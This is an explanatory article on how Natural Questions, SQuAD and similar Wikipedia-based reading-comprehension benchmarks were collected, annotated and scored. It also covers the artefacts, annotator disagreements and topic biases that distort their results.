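# Natural Questions and other Wikipedia-based reading tests: how they were built and what distorts their scores

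## What a reading-comprehension benchmark is and what counts as an artefact

Natural Questions, a dataset Google published in 2019, pairs real Google search queries with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators marked the answer on each page or recorded that they could not find one. Researchers use the dataset as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing computer systems. It tests reading comprehension, the ability to answer a question from a given text. Several other benchmarks draw on Wikipedia in a similar way. The best known is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which a group at Stanford released in 2016.

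A system can score well on a reading-comprehension test without reading well if the question writers left clues in the wording or if it learned the answers during training. A system that reads well can also lose points when the recorded answer is wrong, or is right but phrased differently from the system's own. These distortions are called artefacts.

### Questions, passages and scores

In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) describe a benchmark as a list of entries (Q, A, P), each with a question, an expected answer and a paragraph. The system is given Q and P and returns its own answer, and the score depends on how closely that answer agrees with A. A is usually called the gold answer, which means only that somebody recorded it as correct.

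In some benchmarks, the system chooses from a list of options or writes its own answer. SQuAD uses the extractive format, in which the answer must be a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of the field, gives a short example in which the passage is "Einstein was born in 1879", the question is "When was Einstein born?", and the answer is "1879". Extractive data is fairly easy to produce, since people only have to highlight answers, and easy to score. However, the format only allows questions whose answers the text states outright.

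Two scores are standard, and Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, define both. Each ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer equals any of the gold answers and 0 otherwise. One SQuAD question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the gold answer is "gravity". The answer "the gravity" scores 1 because scoring ignores articles such as "the", but "under gravity", the passage's own wording, scores 0.

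Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of the system's words that also occur in the gold answer, and R the share of the gold answer's words that the system produced. Then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the gold answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system says "monsoon trough". The metric ignores articles, so the gold answer has four words. It contains both of the system's words, so P = 1, but the system produced only two of the four, so R = 0.5. F1 is therefore 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several gold answers, the highest F1 counts. The dataset's score is the average over all questions.

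Token F1 counts matching words without regard to meaning. If the gold answer is "19 October 1512" and a system answers "19 October 1521", two of the three words match and the F1 is again 0.67, so a wrong date scores the same as the harmlessly shortened answer about the monsoon trough.

### How SQuAD was made

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly chose 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of importance based on links. They removed pictures, tables and paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. They then paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $9 an hour to write up to five questions per paragraph and highlight each answer in the text. The workers had about four minutes per paragraph and produced 107,785 questions. A tenth of the articles went into a development set and another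 tenth into a test set. Other workers answered every question in these two sets at least twice more.

The question writers read the paragraph first, so they already knew the answer and had Wikipedia's wording on the screen when they wrote the question. To discourage them from reusing that wording, Rajpurkar and colleagues put a reminder above each paragraph and disabled copying and pasting.

This helped only partly. One question about the precipitation paragraph reads "What is another main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail?" The paragraph contains the sentence "The main forms of precipitation include drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail". A program that only matches words will find that sentence, and the answer, graupel, is the one item in the list that the question leaves out. In *Natural Questions*, the paper that introduced Google's dataset, Kwiatkowski,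 Palomaki and colleagues observe that SQuAD's annotators often borrowed part of the paragraph to make a question. In *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber attribute this to the text having primed the workers with its wording and to the workers writing as fast as they could.

Question writers rarely copied a passage's wording exactly. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand and found that every one differed from its answer sentence in vocabulary or sentence structure. In a third of them, synonyms were the main link between the two. Even so, their simple statistical model, which relied on matching words and on grammar, picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time. Its token F1 was only 51.0%, so most of the difficulty lay in choosing the right words within the sentence. Other researchers later showed that they could easily fool systems trained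 on SQuAD by adding distracting sentences to the passages.

### Questions from people who did not know the answer

Other groups took their questions from people who wanted to find something out. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015), in *WIKIQA*, selected 3,047 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. They kept queries that looked like questions, that at least five users had typed and that had led to clicks on Wikipedia. Crowdworkers then judged which sentences in the opening summary of the Wikipedia page answered each question. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *MS MARCO*, used 1,010,916 Bing queries, with passages from the whole web and answers that human editors wrote themselves. Natural Questions uses Google queries and entire Wikipedia pages.

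Rogers and colleagues call such questions information-seeking, and call questions probing when the writer already knows the answer. Probing questions are not bad in themselves. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber point out that quiz writers also know their answers, and often take pride in questions that separate strong players from weak ones. In their view, SQuAD also used writers who knew the answers, but it did not follow the principles that make a quiz a good test.

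Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, a comparable dataset in 11 languages, argue that questions make a fairer test when the people asking them have not seen the answer, because they cannot echo its words. The question and the passage then come from people with different vocabularies, so matching words helps a system less. For example, one user in Natural Questions asked "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode". The marked passage never uses the word "calls". It lists "Bluetooth, telephony, and Wi-Fi" as disabled by the setting, so the reader has to connect telephony with calls.

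Yang and colleagues found early evidence that words shared between question and answer inflate the scores of simple systems. They compared WikiQA with QASent, an older dataset that included a candidate sentence only if it shared a content word with the question. On QASent, a program that only counted shared words ranked the answer sentences better than a neural network did, scoring 0.592 against the network's 0.559 on a scale from 0 to 1. In WikiQA, where 20.3% of the answers share no content word with the question, the program scored 0.489 and the network 0.619. The problem with QASent came from how its makers filtered sentences, which is separate from who asked the questions, and some of QASent's questions also came from search logs.

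Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, come closer to isolating the effect of what the asker knew. They took five sets of questions and had systems search all of Wikipedia for the answers instead of giving them a passage. They compared BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, with a neural search they trained on questions and answers. The last two columns show the percentage of test questions answered with an exact match.

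| Dataset | Writer knew the answer | Writer saw the passage | BM25 | Trained search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | no | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | no | no | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | no | no | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | yes | no | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | yes | yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

Word matching won only where the question writer knew the answer. The SQuAD row probably overstates the effect, because all of SQuAD's questions come from 536 articles. Lee and colleagues consider that a reason not to train a search system on the dataset at all. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, does not have this problem, and word matching led by only two points there.

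Clark and colleagues also cite the 2020 leaderboards, on which systems had mostly solved SQuAD but not Natural Questions. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports the same difference as of January 2021. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Natural Questions is the harder task however the questions are worded. It supplies a whole page that may not contain an answer, while the original SQuAD supplies one paragraph that is supposed to contain it.

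Collecting questions from people who do not know the answers also has drawbacks. These people often cannot ask precisely. Clark and colleagues give the example "What is sugar made from?", where the asker may want a chemical formula or the name of a plant. Somebody else then has to find the answer, usually with a search tool, and Lee and colleagues warn that this biases the data towards whatever the tool returns. The word "natural" can also mislead. Rogers and colleagues object that Google queries are in no way representative of the questions a person asks in a day.

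### What counts as an artefact

The clearest demonstration of an artefact comes from a related task, natural language inference. A system takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowdworkers were given a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type.

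Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from another that they have not seen, but the classifier still chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set. Always guessing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier reached about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

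The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, many of them used "nobody" or "no", or described the people in the scene as sleeping. For a neutral sentence they added a purpose or a reason, which also made it longer, and half of all hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. For an entailment they replaced a specific word with a more general one. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample premise was "Two dogs are running through a field" and their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished data.

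Other datasets share SNLI's problem. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a model given only the hypothesis, without the premise, clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. The problem persists, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again trains a hypothesis-only model as part of an attempt to counter it.

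To test how much such clues contribute to a full system's score, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three systems that saw both sentences scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the clues. That seems right, and the overall score was inflated, but the classifier's clues point to the wrong label on the hard part, so the system must have used something else to score 72.7% there.

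Gururangan and colleagues used "annotation artifacts" for patterns that arise from the way crowdworkers write. For question answering, the term has to cover any regularity or defect that comes from how a dataset was made and that changes scores without reflecting reading ability. An artefact can be present even when every example is correct. A contradiction containing "nobody" is valid, but if too many contradictions contain the word, a model can guess the label from it. Such patterns are awkward to remove, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

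Some artefacts raise scores because they let a system reach the answer without reading. Schlegel and colleagues found an example in HotpotQA, whose makers wanted questions that require several Wikipedia passages. One question asks for the 2010 population of the city that lies 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. A careful reader would work out from the first passage that the city is Smyrna, Georgia, and then look for Smyrna's population in another. A system can skip these steps by picking the only sentence in the passages that contains "2010", which also contains the answer.

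Other artefacts lower scores by causing a good reader's answers to be marked wrong. SQuAD includes the question "What is the main goal of criminal punishment?" for a passage that mentions only "a major goal". In 6.1% of their hand-labelled sample, Rajpurkar and colleagues either disagreed with the gold answer or thought the question had no single answer. Strict scoring also lowers scores. When they treated one crowdworker's answers as a system's output and scored them against the other workers' answers, the crowdworker scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% token F1 on the test set. In most of the mismatches, both people had understood the passage but highlighted slightly different stretches of it.

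The two effects can cancel out. A system that gains five points from clues and loses five to faulty gold answers gets the same score it would have got on a clean test.

### Reading, finding and recalling

Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on which ability a test is meant to measure. A reading-comprehension test gives the system the relevant passage. Other tests require it to find a passage first, which *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compares to taking an open-book exam. In a closed-book test, the system must answer from what it stored in training.

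The same questions can be used for all three. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) takes SQuAD's development questions, removes the paragraphs and has systems look for the answers in 5,075,182 Wikipedia articles. Some of the questions are unclear without their paragraphs. One asks which other AAA auto club, besides the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide", and it is hard to tell what divide that is.

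Recall is harder to prevent than search, because withholding Wikipedia does not remove what a model has already learned. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions without a passage, while a counterpart trained on anonymised text, so that it would store few facts, answered 1.9%. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests a family of small models on both SQuAD and Natural Questions. All of them did much better with a passage than without, but the larger ones answered more questions from memory and gained proportionally less from the text. Such recall is an artefact when a test is meant to measure reading, but it is a legitimate way to answer NQ-Open, the version of Natural Questions that comes without pages.

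## How the questions, pages and answers of Natural Questions were collected

Natural Questions pairs the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" with the Wikipedia article on Booth and the gold answer "jet-black". Before it entered the dataset, the query had to pass an automatic filter and a Google search, and an annotator then made three decisions about it. Each step let some kinds of question through more easily than others, so a score on Natural Questions is an average over a skewed sample of what people ask Google.

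### Filtering the queries

Kwiatkowski and colleagues started with anonymised Google search queries of eight words or more that several users had typed within a short period. The question about Booth has seven words, but it probably qualified because the software treated the "s" after the apostrophe as a separate word, since other questions in the dataset have spellings such as "the world s largest ice sheet".

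A query also had to match at least one of five patterns. Kwiatkowski and colleagues illustrate most of them:

| No. | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | "who", "when" or "where" at the start, then a finite form of "do" (such as "does") or a modal verb (such as "can") | where does the nature conservancy get its funding |
| 1b | "who", "when" or "where" at the start, then a finite form of "be" or "have", with another verb later on | who is the song killing me softly written about |
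| 2 | "who" at the start, then any verb except a finite form of "be" | who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s |
| 3 | several entities, plus an adjective, adverb, verb or determiner | (none) |
| 4 | a categorical noun phrase right after a preposition or relative clause | how far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio |
| 5 | a categorical noun phrase at the end, and no preposition or relative clause | american comedian on have i got news for you |

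An entity here is a particular thing, such as a person or a place. A categorical noun phrase names a kind of thing, such as "comedian". Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected these phrases by searching text for wordings like "fruits such as apples", where one word names a category that includes the other.

The last two examples appear to have the wrong pattern numbers. The question about Chardon names two places and contains a verb, which fits the third pattern. The query about the comedian contains prepositions, which the fifth pattern excludes. The Booth question begins with "what", so it must have matched one of the last three patterns.

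The patterns were meant to remove queries that are not questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked by hand and found that most questions of eight words or more passed, except those beginning with "how to". A few odd queries also passed, including "meaning of the cats in the cradle song" and the unfinished sentence "systemic lupus erythematosus is a condition that sometimes".

Questions that start with "who", "when" or "where" easily match the first two patterns. Of the 34 sample questions that Kwiatkowski and colleagues print, 24 start with one of these words, five with "what" and three with "how". "Who", "when" and "where" questions usually ask for a name, a date or a place, and can be answered in a few words.

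The Natural Questions filter had no pattern for yes/no questions, which make up only about 1% of the dataset. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, considered that too few, so they repeated the collection process with a filter that required queries to begin with one of 13 words, such as "did", "is" or "can". They collected about 13,000 new yes/no questions and added some 3,000 from Natural Questions. Few such questions are about simple facts. The researchers suggest this is because someone who wants to know Barack Obama's age will ask "When was Obama born?" rather than "Was Obama born in 1962?"

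The minimum length excluded far more queries than the patterns could have. *Analysis of Long Queries in a Large Scale Search Log* (Bendersky and Croft, 2009) examined about 15 million queries typed into Microsoft's MSN Search in one month. The average query had 2.4 words, and 90.3% had four words or fewer. Only 106,587 queries, or 0.7%, had between five and twelve words and began with a question word or a verb such as "does". Those figures are old, and queries have probably grown longer with voice search. *Information Retrieval with Verbose Queries* (Gupta and Bendersky, 2015) reports that about 15% of queries have five or more words, and cites experiments in which spoken queries averaged 23 words and written ones fewer than 10.

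The eight-word minimum for Natural Questions would exclude many ordinary questions to Google, because it is close to the average length in a later dataset of such questions. That dataset, *GooAQ* (2021), contains about five million questions from Google's autocomplete feature, which suggests popular ways to finish a query. They average about eight tokens (words or punctuation marks), even after the removal of everything under five tokens.

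Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose long queries because their complexity makes the test harder. Long queries may also be clearer, since Gupta and Bendersky note that people often lengthen a query to describe a narrow need. For example, the full question about Booth shows what the user wants to know, which others would have to guess from "booth hair".

Natural Questions lacks "how to" questions, which matters more now than in 2019 because people ask chatbots so many of them. According to a study of ChatGPT use cited in *How2Everything* (2026), how-to advice accounts for about 8.5% of conversations and ranks fourth among 23 categories. Requests for specific information, which Natural Questions covers, account for 18.3%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that future datasets could add "how to" questions, shorter queries and sources other than Wikipedia.

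Several users must have typed a query within a short period for it to be included, which favours questions that many people have at the same time. One sample question is "when does season 15 of ncis come out", about an American crime series. Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not report how many queries each filter removed, so it is hard to tell how much each one shaped the dataset.

### Choosing the page

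Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the surviving queries through Google's search engine. They kept only the queries with at least one Wikipedia page in the top five results, and paired each with the highest-ranked Wikipedia page.

The search sometimes returned a page that a reader might not expect. For "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", it returned the article "Royal sign-manual", which explains that the R stands for Regina, the Latin for queen. This pair would be unlikely to appear in a dataset whose makers picked an article first and then asked people to write questions about it.

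Kwiatkowski and colleagues used Wikipedia because it is an important source of facts and, they believe, is written much like other factual sources on the web. They concede that the choice may introduce biases. A question will usually drop out at this step if Wikipedia barely covers its topic, or if five other websites rank higher even though Wikipedia has the answer.

The search also returns pages that do not answer the question, because a page can rank highly for covering the right subject without containing the particular fact. The annotator sees only one page, so an answer in another Wikipedia article does not count. Bendersky and Croft found that the typical MSN user clicked on the first result after a short query but on the third after a question. If Google also ranked pages less well for questions, the highest-ranked Wikipedia page would often have been the wrong one to read.

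Many questions in the dataset share the same popular pages. No two questions have exactly the same wording, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues divided them at random into training, development and test sets. They did not separate the pages in the same way, and 79% of the pages in the development set also appear in the training set. A system can therefore be evaluated on a page it was trained on, though with a different question.

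Google distributes each question with the HTML of the page that the annotator saw. This keeps the question, page and answer consistent even after editors change the Wikipedia article. For example, the answer to the NCIS question must come from the saved page, even though the season came out long ago.

### Three decisions by one annotator

About 50 annotators worked on the dataset. One person took each question through all three stages, in 80 seconds on average. At that rate, the published annotations would have taken about 8,600 hours, or about 170 hours per annotator.

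The annotator first sees only the question and decides whether it is good or bad. A good question, such as the one about Booth's hair, asks for facts and can be answered with an entity or an explanation. A bad question is ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a clearly false assumption, a request for an opinion, or not clearly a request for factual information. If the annotator judges the question bad, they do no further work on it.

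Annotators who judge the question alone cannot call it bad merely because they had trouble finding the answer, but they also cannot notice an ambiguity that only the page reveals. *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives the example "Who says that which we call a rose?" The question looks clear, but the dataset lists both Juliet, who speaks the line, and William Shakespeare, who wrote it, as gold answers.

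Different paragraphs of a long page can also give conflicting answers to the same question. This was one reason Clark, Lee and colleagues, who used the same first stage for BoolQ, gave systems only the passage that the annotator had selected. Natural Questions includes the whole page, so this ambiguity remains.

Whether a question seems ambiguous also depends on what the annotator already knows. Someone from Ohio may find "who won the election for mayor of cleveland" clear, while someone else may wonder which election, or even which Cleveland, is meant. Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not describe the annotators' backgrounds, which is normal in this field. For *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks, including Natural Questions. Of the 29 that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information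 about them, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity.

For a good question, the annotator looks on the Wikipedia page for a long answer, which is a single paragraph, table, list or list item that contains everything a reader needs to work out the answer. The annotator should choose the smallest element that is sufficient, or the earliest on the page if there are several.

For the Booth question, the long answer is a paragraph about the actor's looks and talent. It describes him as 5 feet 8 inches tall with jet-black hair, and quotes a journalist on his "curling hair, like a Corinthian capital", so a reader has to work out which of the two remarks about hair gives its colour.

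The rule about the earliest element is needed because Wikipedia articles often contain the same fact in several places. The article on incandescent light bulbs, for instance, discusses tungsten filaments in at least seven passages. Without the rule, two annotators who found the same fact in different passages would record different gold answers. Even with the rule, their answers may differ if one considers a brief mention near the top sufficient and the other reads on to a fuller explanation.

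Under this rule, a system may lose the point for selecting a later passage that contains the same information. The rule also moves gold answers towards the top of the page, which helps any system that prefers early passages.

If no single element is enough, the annotator marks "no answer", even when the page spreads the information over several paragraphs. No gold answer in Natural Questions therefore requires a reader to combine separate paragraphs, although a reader may have to combine sentences within one.

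In Google's announcement of the dataset, Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that annotators read through the entire page as if the question were their own, but the annotators must often have skimmed and could have missed answers. They spent an average of 80 seconds on a question. Good questions must have received somewhat more, because the average includes bad questions, which take little time because the annotator never opens the page. But a person reading at a normal speed gets through perhaps 300 words in 80 seconds, and many Wikipedia articles run to thousands.

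For the short answer, the annotator highlights the entity or entities within the long answer that answer the question, in this case "jet-black". The annotator can instead choose "yes" or "no", or indicate that no short answer is possible. The answer to "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode" is "no". The question about Queen Elizabeth's signature has no short answer, because the reason takes a sentence or two to explain.

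### Sizes and proportions

The dataset contains 307,373 training examples, 7,830 development examples and 7,842 test examples, and Google did not publish the test set. One annotator labelled each training example, while five labelled each development and test example so that the official score could allow for disagreement among annotators.

The training examples ended up in these groups:

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number | Example |
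|---|---|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% | 43,000 | |
| Good question, no answer on the page | 37% | 114,000 | |
| Long answer only | 13% | 40,000 | why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r |
| Long answer and short answer | 35% | 108,000 | what color was john wilkes booth's hair |
| Long answer and yes or no | 1% | 3,000 | can you make and receive calls in airplane mode |

Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the examples and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. Excluding the bad questions, they found a long answer for 57%.

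Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the other 51% of questions in the dataset, including the bad ones, because they regard deciding whether to answer as a central part of the task. The first stage gives an ambiguous question a null answer, the same label that a clear question receives when the page lacks the fact. A system that gives a sensible answer to a question the annotator thought ambiguous will therefore lose the point.

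Paragraphs make up 73% of the long answers, whole tables 19%, lists 3%, single list items 3% and single table rows 1%. SQuAD contains only paragraphs. Including tables allows questions whose answers Wikipedia seldom states in sentences, and it requires a system to relate a cell to its row and column.

### Topics and people in the questions

The combined effect of the filters shows in the questions' topics. Gor and colleagues used a Google tool to find the people mentioned in several datasets, then looked up each person's gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. From Natural Questions they took only the examples with short answers, about 32% of which mention a person. Each percentage in the table is a share of the training questions that involve people, and a question can count in more than one row.

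| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75.7 | 87.8 | 83.8 |
| Women | 27.5 | 13.4 | 20.5 |
| People from the United States | 59.6 | 32.7 | 31.3 |
| Film and television | 39.2 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Music | 24.1 | 13.6 | 16.5 |
| Politics | 12.0 | 37.0 | 21.2 |
| Science and technology | 3.6 | 13.7 | 5.4 |

Natural Questions has the most questions about entertainers and Americans, and the fewest about politicians and scientists. It also has the most about women, which Gor and colleagues attribute to its focus on entertainment and sport.

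Some of this must reflect what people search for, but the filter probably contributes, because a pattern that selects questions beginning with "who" will collect many about actors and singers. When Clark, Lee and colleagues sorted 200 BoolQ questions by topic, 22% were about entertainment and 22% were about nature or science. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Gor and colleagues counted only people and BoolQ covers all subjects. But BoolQ's questions came from the same search engine and went through the same search step, and the main difference was the list of opening words used to select them.

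Researchers disagree about how well the dataset covers the world. *Dataset Geography* (2021) maps the people, places and other entities in several datasets and cites Natural Questions as a good example of a representative one. Natural Questions includes entities from almost every country, and about 80% of its entities belong to countries where English is spoken. The English parts of TyDi QA and MLQA, another multilingual dataset, were less representative. Their makers started from Wikipedia articles, and the maps show almost no entities from Kenya, South Africa or Nigeria, where many people speak English.

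Kraft and colleagues were less impressed, finding that most places in the benchmarks they studied are in North America and Western Europe, and that Natural Questions has only slightly more places in Africa, South America and Australia than most of the others. The two findings are compatible because a dataset of this size can mention nearly every country and still be mostly about a few of them. A dataset drawn from English queries can also have 80% of its entities in English-speaking countries just because so many of the entities are American.

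Such an imbalance changes the average score if systems answer questions on some topics more accurately than on others. Gor and colleagues tested this with a system based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On the development set, it correctly answered 82% of the questions about women and 71% of those about men. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features, such as the person's profession and whether the question had several gold answers.

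Profession seemed to matter more. With the other features held constant, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for questions involving someone from science or technology. The evidence is weak (p = 0.067), partly because there were few such questions. If the effect is real, scores on Natural Questions are higher than they would be if the dataset had more questions about scientists. A different system had no such trouble with scientists on TriviaQA, so the cause may be the way science questions are asked in Natural Questions, not the subject itself. Gor and colleagues could conclude almost nothing about women scientists because the dataset contains too few questions about them.

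## How annotators disagreed and how the official score allows for it

A single annotator labeled each training question in Natural Questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked the quality of these labels by judging a sample of answers themselves and by giving the same questions to 24 more annotators. Annotators often disagreed even when none of them had made a mistake, so the official score compares a system's answer with the answers of five annotators.

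### The expert check

The sample was 139 annotations drawn at random from those in which the annotator had marked a long answer. The four judges were the paper's first four authors, who had also written the annotators' guidelines. They first judged the annotations separately, then met to settle their disagreements. For each annotation, they saw the question and the marked passage and chose one of three verdicts.

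| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Clear beyond a reasonable doubt | "who played will on as the world turns", with a passage that names the actor, Jesse Soffer |
| Correct but debatable | Would satisfy a reasonable person, but another could reasonably doubt it | "who was the first person to see earth from space", with a passage that calls Yuri Gagarin the first human in outer space |
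| Wrong | No convincing evidence that the answer is correct | "what did dorothy ask the wizard of oz", with a passage in which a witch tells Dorothy to ask him for help |

The judges thought Gagarin was probably the right answer, but the passage did not establish that his spacecraft had a window.

They then repeated the exercise for short answers.

| Verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
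| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues added the first two rows together and reported a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. When Google announced the dataset, it described the annotations as 90% accurate. If only the undisputed answers counted, precision would be 59% for long answers and 51% for short ones.

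There is a good case for including the debatable answers, because most people who typed the question would be glad to get them. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues also write that an annotator would be justified in either marking such a passage or leaving it unmarked, so a null answer would have been just as defensible for nearly a third of the long answers. The 90% is a reasonable estimate of how many recorded answers are usable, though it greatly overstates how many of them every good reader would have recorded.

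The sample is also small, at 139 items, so the margin of error on the 90% is about five percentage points either way. Because the judges saw only the marked passage, they could not tell whether the annotator had overlooked a better one higher up the page. They also did not check null answers, so the study does not measure how many answers the annotators missed.

Some wrong gold answers are easy to recognise. *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer* (Wang, Shou and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the question "is an end of terraced house semi detached", for which the gold answer is "yes". The long answer is a paragraph about housing in Montreal. It mentions that semi-detached homes are less popular there than in other large Canadian cities, which doesn't answer the question, so a system that reads the page correctly will be marked wrong.

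### Twenty-five annotators per question

With the 24 extra annotators, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 opinions on each of the 139 questions. They compared the share of annotators who marked any long answer with the experts' verdict on the original answer. The original answer was nearly always correct when more than 80% had marked one, and usually wrong when fewer than 20% had. Most questions that divided the annotators had debatable answers.

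At least 40% of the annotators marked a long answer for 122 of the questions, and the experts accepted the original answer, as correct or debatable, for 114 of these. They rejected six of the remaining 17. (The paper prints this count as 11, but only six fits the 35% printed beside it and the total of about 14 wrong answers.)

Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the counts for four questions, each out of 25 annotators:

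| Question | Experts' verdict on the passage | Marked any long answer | Marked this passage | Gave any short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo | correct | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| when are hops added to the brewing process | debatable | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| what did dorothy ask the wizard of oz | wrong | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| what does the word china mean in chinese | debatable | 6 | 3 | 3 |

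The passage about hops explains that brewers boil the liquid with hops after mashing the grain. Four annotators chose this passage, nine chose something else on the page, and twelve decided that the page had no answer.

Such a wide spread of passages was unusual. On average, the most popular long answer to a question made up 83% of the long answers that annotators marked, and the top two made up 96%. Annotators who found an answer therefore mostly agreed on where it was, and there was more disagreement about whether the page had one.

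Short answers varied more because annotators could start and stop highlighting wherever they liked. The most popular short answer accounted for 64% of the total and the top three for 90%. For the question about the imperial palace, the experts accepted "The Imperial Family", but only three of the 22 annotators who gave a short answer highlighted exactly those words.

The most extreme case was "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Six annotators highlighted "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four just "lungs". Another six chose more precise phrases that named the valve and the arteries the blood passes through. The last five decided that no short answer was adequate. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count 11 distinct answers, all of them correct, although their breakdown seems to leave room for only nine. If one annotator's words were the only gold answer, a system that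 gave a correct answer would usually get no credit.

### The official rule

For this reason, the official score relies on the five annotations that each development and test question received. For long answers, it works as follows:

1. Count how many of the five annotators marked a long answer.
2. If at least two did, the system must give a long answer, and it must be the same as one of theirs.
3. If none or only one did, the system must give a null answer.

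Suppose one annotator marks the first paragraph, another marks the fourth, and three find no answer. A system gets the point for either paragraph but not for a null answer, even though most annotators gave one. If instead one annotator marks the first paragraph and the other four find no answer, only a null answer gets the point.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues set the threshold at two of five annotators partly because, in the 25-way results, the experts rejected few answers once 40% of annotators had found one. More questions count as answerable under this rule than with a single annotator. Single annotators found a long answer for 49% of the training questions, but the rule requires one for 4,608 of the 7,830 development questions, or 59%.

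The rule for short answers is the same, except that when an annotator highlighted several things, the system must give the complete set to match that annotator. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* gives the example of a question asking for the members of the Beatles, where a system has to name all four to match an annotator who did. On NQ-Open, which compares answers as strings, "Ringo Starr" would be enough.

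The leaderboard summarises the results with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correctly answered questions among those that require an answer. F1 combines the two with the same formula as token F1, but it counts whole questions, so a partly correct answer earns no credit.

Wang and colleagues give full counts for one of their systems on the development set. Of the 4,608 questions that required a long answer, it answered 3,347 correctly and 334 wrongly, and gave a null answer to the other 927. It also wrongly answered 534 of the 3,222 questions that required a null answer. Its precision was therefore 79.4% (3,347 correct out of 4,215 answers), its recall was 72.6% (3,347 out of 4,608), and its F1 was 75.9. Its 2,688 correct null answers are not counted in these figures, so a system gains from a correct null answer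 only by avoiding a mistake that would have lowered its precision.

Five annotators are still so few that, on some questions, even a perfect reader cannot know which response will earn the point. Nine of the 25 annotators found an answer to the question about Dorothy. If five of the 25 had labelled it for the test set, there would have been about a 60% chance that at least two of them found an answer. A system would then have had to give an answer to earn the point, even though the experts thought the passage wrong. For the question about the word "China", which six annotators answered, the chance is about a third.

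### How a system can outscore a person without reading better

The rule also allows a system trained on single annotators' answers to score higher than a single annotator, a consequence that Kwiatkowski and colleagues call critical.

If 40% of annotators would mark a particular passage as the answer to a question and the other 60% would give a null answer, the chance that none of the five who label it for the test marks the passage is 0.6⁵, or 0.078. The chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 0.259. A null answer is correct in both cases, so the probability that it is correct is 0.337, and the probability that the passage is correct is 0.663.

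| What the system does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always gives the passage | 0.66 |
| Always gives a null answer | 0.34 |
| Imitates a randomly chosen annotator | 0.4 × 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.34 = 0.47 |

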